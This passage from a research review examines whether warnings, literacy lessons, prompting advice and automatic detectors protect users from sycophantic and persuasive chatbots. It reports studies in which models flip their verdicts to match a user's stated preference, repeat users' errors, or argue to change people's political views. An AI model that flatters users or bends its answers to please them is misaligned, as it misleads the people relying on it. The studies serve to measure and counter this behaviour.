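*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports the same result in politics, where a different one might be expected because people are used to being on their guard. Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that flattering chatbots produce in political discussions.

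Warnings seem to work better when the chatbot argues with people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which the researchers instructed a chatbot to change participants' minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political topics. The chatbot argued against nearly everyone's starting position. Some participants first read a short warning that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side.

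The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), though this estimate depends somewhat on the method of averaging. Without a warning, opinions moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced that movement by only about 2 points.

A warning might work against persuasion but fail against flattery because resisting flattery means giving up a pleasant conclusion, whereas someone who resists persuasion keeps her opinion. The persuasion warning also mentioned motives, the same cue that made Campbell and Kirmani's busy shoppers suspicious. The sycophancy banner described a habit without giving a reason for it.

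But the two results may be closer than they look. Based on the published statistics, the warning in the larger persuasion experiment had an effect of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, measured against the variation left after accounting for people's earlier opinions. The sycophancy warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09. Orchinik and Rand measured where each person started, which makes small changes much easier to detect. The label experiment might also have found a small effect with a similar measurement before the chat.

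In one experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some participants exactly which opinion the chatbot would push. This worked no better than the general warning (p = .86), which is some evidence against the idea that warnings fail because they are too general. However, people can know what a chatbot is about to argue without feeling personally at risk.

### More discerning, or only more sceptical

Misinformation researchers say a good warning should produce discernment, meaning that people doubt false claims without also doubting true ones. After a lesson on fake news, people may believe fewer false headlines just because they believe fewer headlines of any kind, so reanalyses of such training look at true headlines too. Orchinik and Rand take this distinction between discernment and general scepticism from Guay and colleagues (2023) and list it as a question for future work. Their warning did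 not significantly lower trust in generative AI in general, which is encouraging. But they did not test a chatbot that was arguing for something accurate, so the warning may have made people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

Puppart and Aru's experiment gives at least a rough measure of whether training calibrates trust, because half of the advice was right. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it well. The longer text took about three and a half minutes more to read. The students then saw eight mathematical puzzles, each with a real ChatGPT answer, and decided whether to use it. In the last row of the table, accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm.

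| | Introduction only | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| d′ calculated from these averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The lesson lowered students' acceptance of wrong advice by 7 percentage points and of right advice by 18, and only the second change is statistically significant. Students became more sceptical, but there is no sign that they became better at telling good advice from bad. They may not have become worse at it either, since the sample was small and the gap between the two changes is less than one standard error.

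Thinking for longer had a similar effect. Students who spent more time on the puzzles with wrong advice accepted less of it (a correlation of −0.41), but those who spent more time on the puzzles with right advice rejected more of it (0.35). Some of them may just have wanted to solve the puzzle themselves, but students who rejected right advice could no longer choose the right answer, because the experimenters had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options that followed.

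Other studies of short lessons have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru describe one in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, as better discernment should, and another in which explicit reminders to verify the AI's information did the same. By contrast, *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from the German research programme TRR 318, reports on two image classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. The AI's advice got worse as the experiments went on. Urging people to be sceptical of it did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

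A longer lesson with practice looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop that explained how language models work and fail, and had them practise judging answers and rewriting questions. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions were poor because they left out essential information. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not attended. Acceptance of the good questions did not differ reliably (74.4% and 79.2%). After accepting a poor question, workshop pupils were also about twice as likely to ask a follow-up (59% against 28%).

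Most of the extra rejections were of answers that deserved it, which is the right pattern. However, the pupils' average d′ of 0.53 was not significantly higher than the other group's 0.28 (p = .15). The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also state that the lesson was not meant to cover detecting sycophancy. The clearest gain was in how pupils responded to a poor answer. This could well carry over to flattery, since Ruth needs a habit of asking a second question more than a lower opinion of chatbots.

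Scepticism does harm when a chatbot is right and the user is wrong. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people in the United States talked with ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy. Warning them that the chatbot was biased against their party made it less able to correct them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. The lesson made them less likely to give in to a persuasive AI, but the researchers note that it might also weaken useful persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise. The lesson raised people's AI literacy scores, but neither those scores nor their trust in AI explained why it worked. A rise in literacy or a fall in trust may therefore be a poor guide to whether a lesson has helped.

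No experiment seems to have run the same test for flattery. Such an experiment would need at least four groups, so that people with and without a warning could each be assigned a flattering or a candid chatbot. A successful warning would lower trust in only the flattering one. If it lowered that trust by 0.18 standard deviations and had no effect on trust in the candid chatbot, researchers would need about 3,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, 50% more than in the label experiment. They would also need questions with known answers, and a candid chatbot that agrees with people who are right.

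### Teaching people to ask differently

Training can also change the chatbot's replies. For *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) recruited 60 people with little chatbot experience, aged 50 on average. For each of four imagined emergencies, participants ranked items by their importance for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. Halfway through, everyone watched an AI literacy video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The other learned to watch for agreement and for their own bias, to leave personal assumptions out of their prompts, and to ask for criticism and evidence.

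GPT-4o's advice depended heavily on the rankings people had already written. Participants' first rankings contained about two items that weren't on the experts' list, and each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in GPT-4o's recommendations. This looks like sycophancy, but GPT-4o might have made some of the same mistakes without seeing the person's ranking, which the researchers didn't test. They also point out that a model may reuse text already in the conversation without any tendency to please.

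After the sycophancy training, the assistant was much less likely to put a participant's wrong item in the same position. Relative to the group with general training, the odds fell to about a quarter (odds ratio 0.26, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the assistant repeated wrong items somewhere in its list as often as before, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate. The paper calls the reduced copying an improvement in the advice but reports no gain in how well the advice matched the experts' ranking. Part of the change may be regression to the mean, because on a related measure the sycophancy group had started with an assistant that followed them unusually closely.

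Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show what awareness alone does. It compares two kinds of advice on prompting, and the specific kind achieved little, perhaps because it asked people to do so much at once. *Ask don't tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, found that turning a user's statement into a question reduces sycophancy more than asking the model not to be sycophantic. This single habit is easy to adopt and works even for people who never notice flattery.

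Better questions make a chatbot's answers more trustworthy, but people also need to learn how much to trust each answer. A well-trained Ruth would ask neutral questions and trust the answers more than the one she got after announcing that the law was on her side. Koyuturk and colleagues measured rankings and replies, so their results don't show whether people adjusted their trust in this way.

### Alerts about particular replies

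If a warning banner stays up through the whole conversation, Ruth can't use it to work out which reply to doubt. Fact-checkers attach their labels to particular claims, and these labels reduce both belief in false content and the sharing of it. An automatic detector could in principle label flattery in the same way, marking the sentence about the rent but not the remark about the missing date.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tested how well sycophancy detectors could work. They asked 17 models neutral questions about whether everyday choices are good or bad, 30 times each, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again as a user who preferred the opposite verdict. If the model's verdict flipped, they counted the reply as sycophantic. Sycophancy rates ranged from 5% for Gemini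 3 Flash to 56% for the small open model Mistral 7B.

The detectors rated each reply without access to the question. The best of them had an average AUROC of 70%, meaning that, given one sycophantic and one candid reply, it would rate the sycophantic one as more suspicious 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74, slightly better than reader B and far worse than reader A. Language models without special training did little better than guessing, on average, when asked to spot the sycophantic replies. No detector did much better than chance on replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer models in the test. Detectors trained on one company's models also did worse on another's. In a separate test, training on nine open models raised the AUROC for OpenAI's models to 79%.

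In the earlier example, the assistant agrees with 78 of the user's 100 answers, and 50 of those agreements are automatic. The table shows how confident the user should be in an answer the assistant agrees with, depending on whether such an alert appears. These figures apply if the detector is equally good at recognising automatic and honest agreement.

| What the user has | Agreement with an alert | Agreement without one |
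|---|---|---|
| A general warning only | no alerts | 69% |
| A detector with an AUROC of 70% | 66% | 73% |
| A detector with an AUROC of 79% | 65% | 75% |
| A perfect detector | 60% | 86% |

With a perfect flattery detector, a user could trust unflagged agreement as much as an honest adviser's. Current detectors would hardly change what she ought to believe. They could even do harm if she took the absence of an alert as proof that there was no flattery and became 86% confident when only 73% was justified.

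The test was harder than real life in some ways. Jiang and colleagues had told the models not to mention the user or the user's preference, which removed the most obvious giveaways, and the detectors couldn't read the question, as one built into a chatbot could. But the test was also easier in another way, because every reply had to begin with a clear verdict. The detectors don't cover praise or emotional validation, the forms of flattery most likely to matter to someone asking about a quarrel, and nobody has yet shown the alerts to users.

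The method Jiang and colleagues used to label their data may be a better basis for an alert than the detectors are. A chatbot could remove the user's opinion from her message, answer the question again in the background, and tell her if the verdict changes. That would give Ruth the most telling cue, a contradiction, without her having to think of checking. The alert would require extra computing and would miss any flattery or error that appears in both answers. Since it would be about her own conversation, it would also test whether general banners fail because people assume the warning is meant for someone else.
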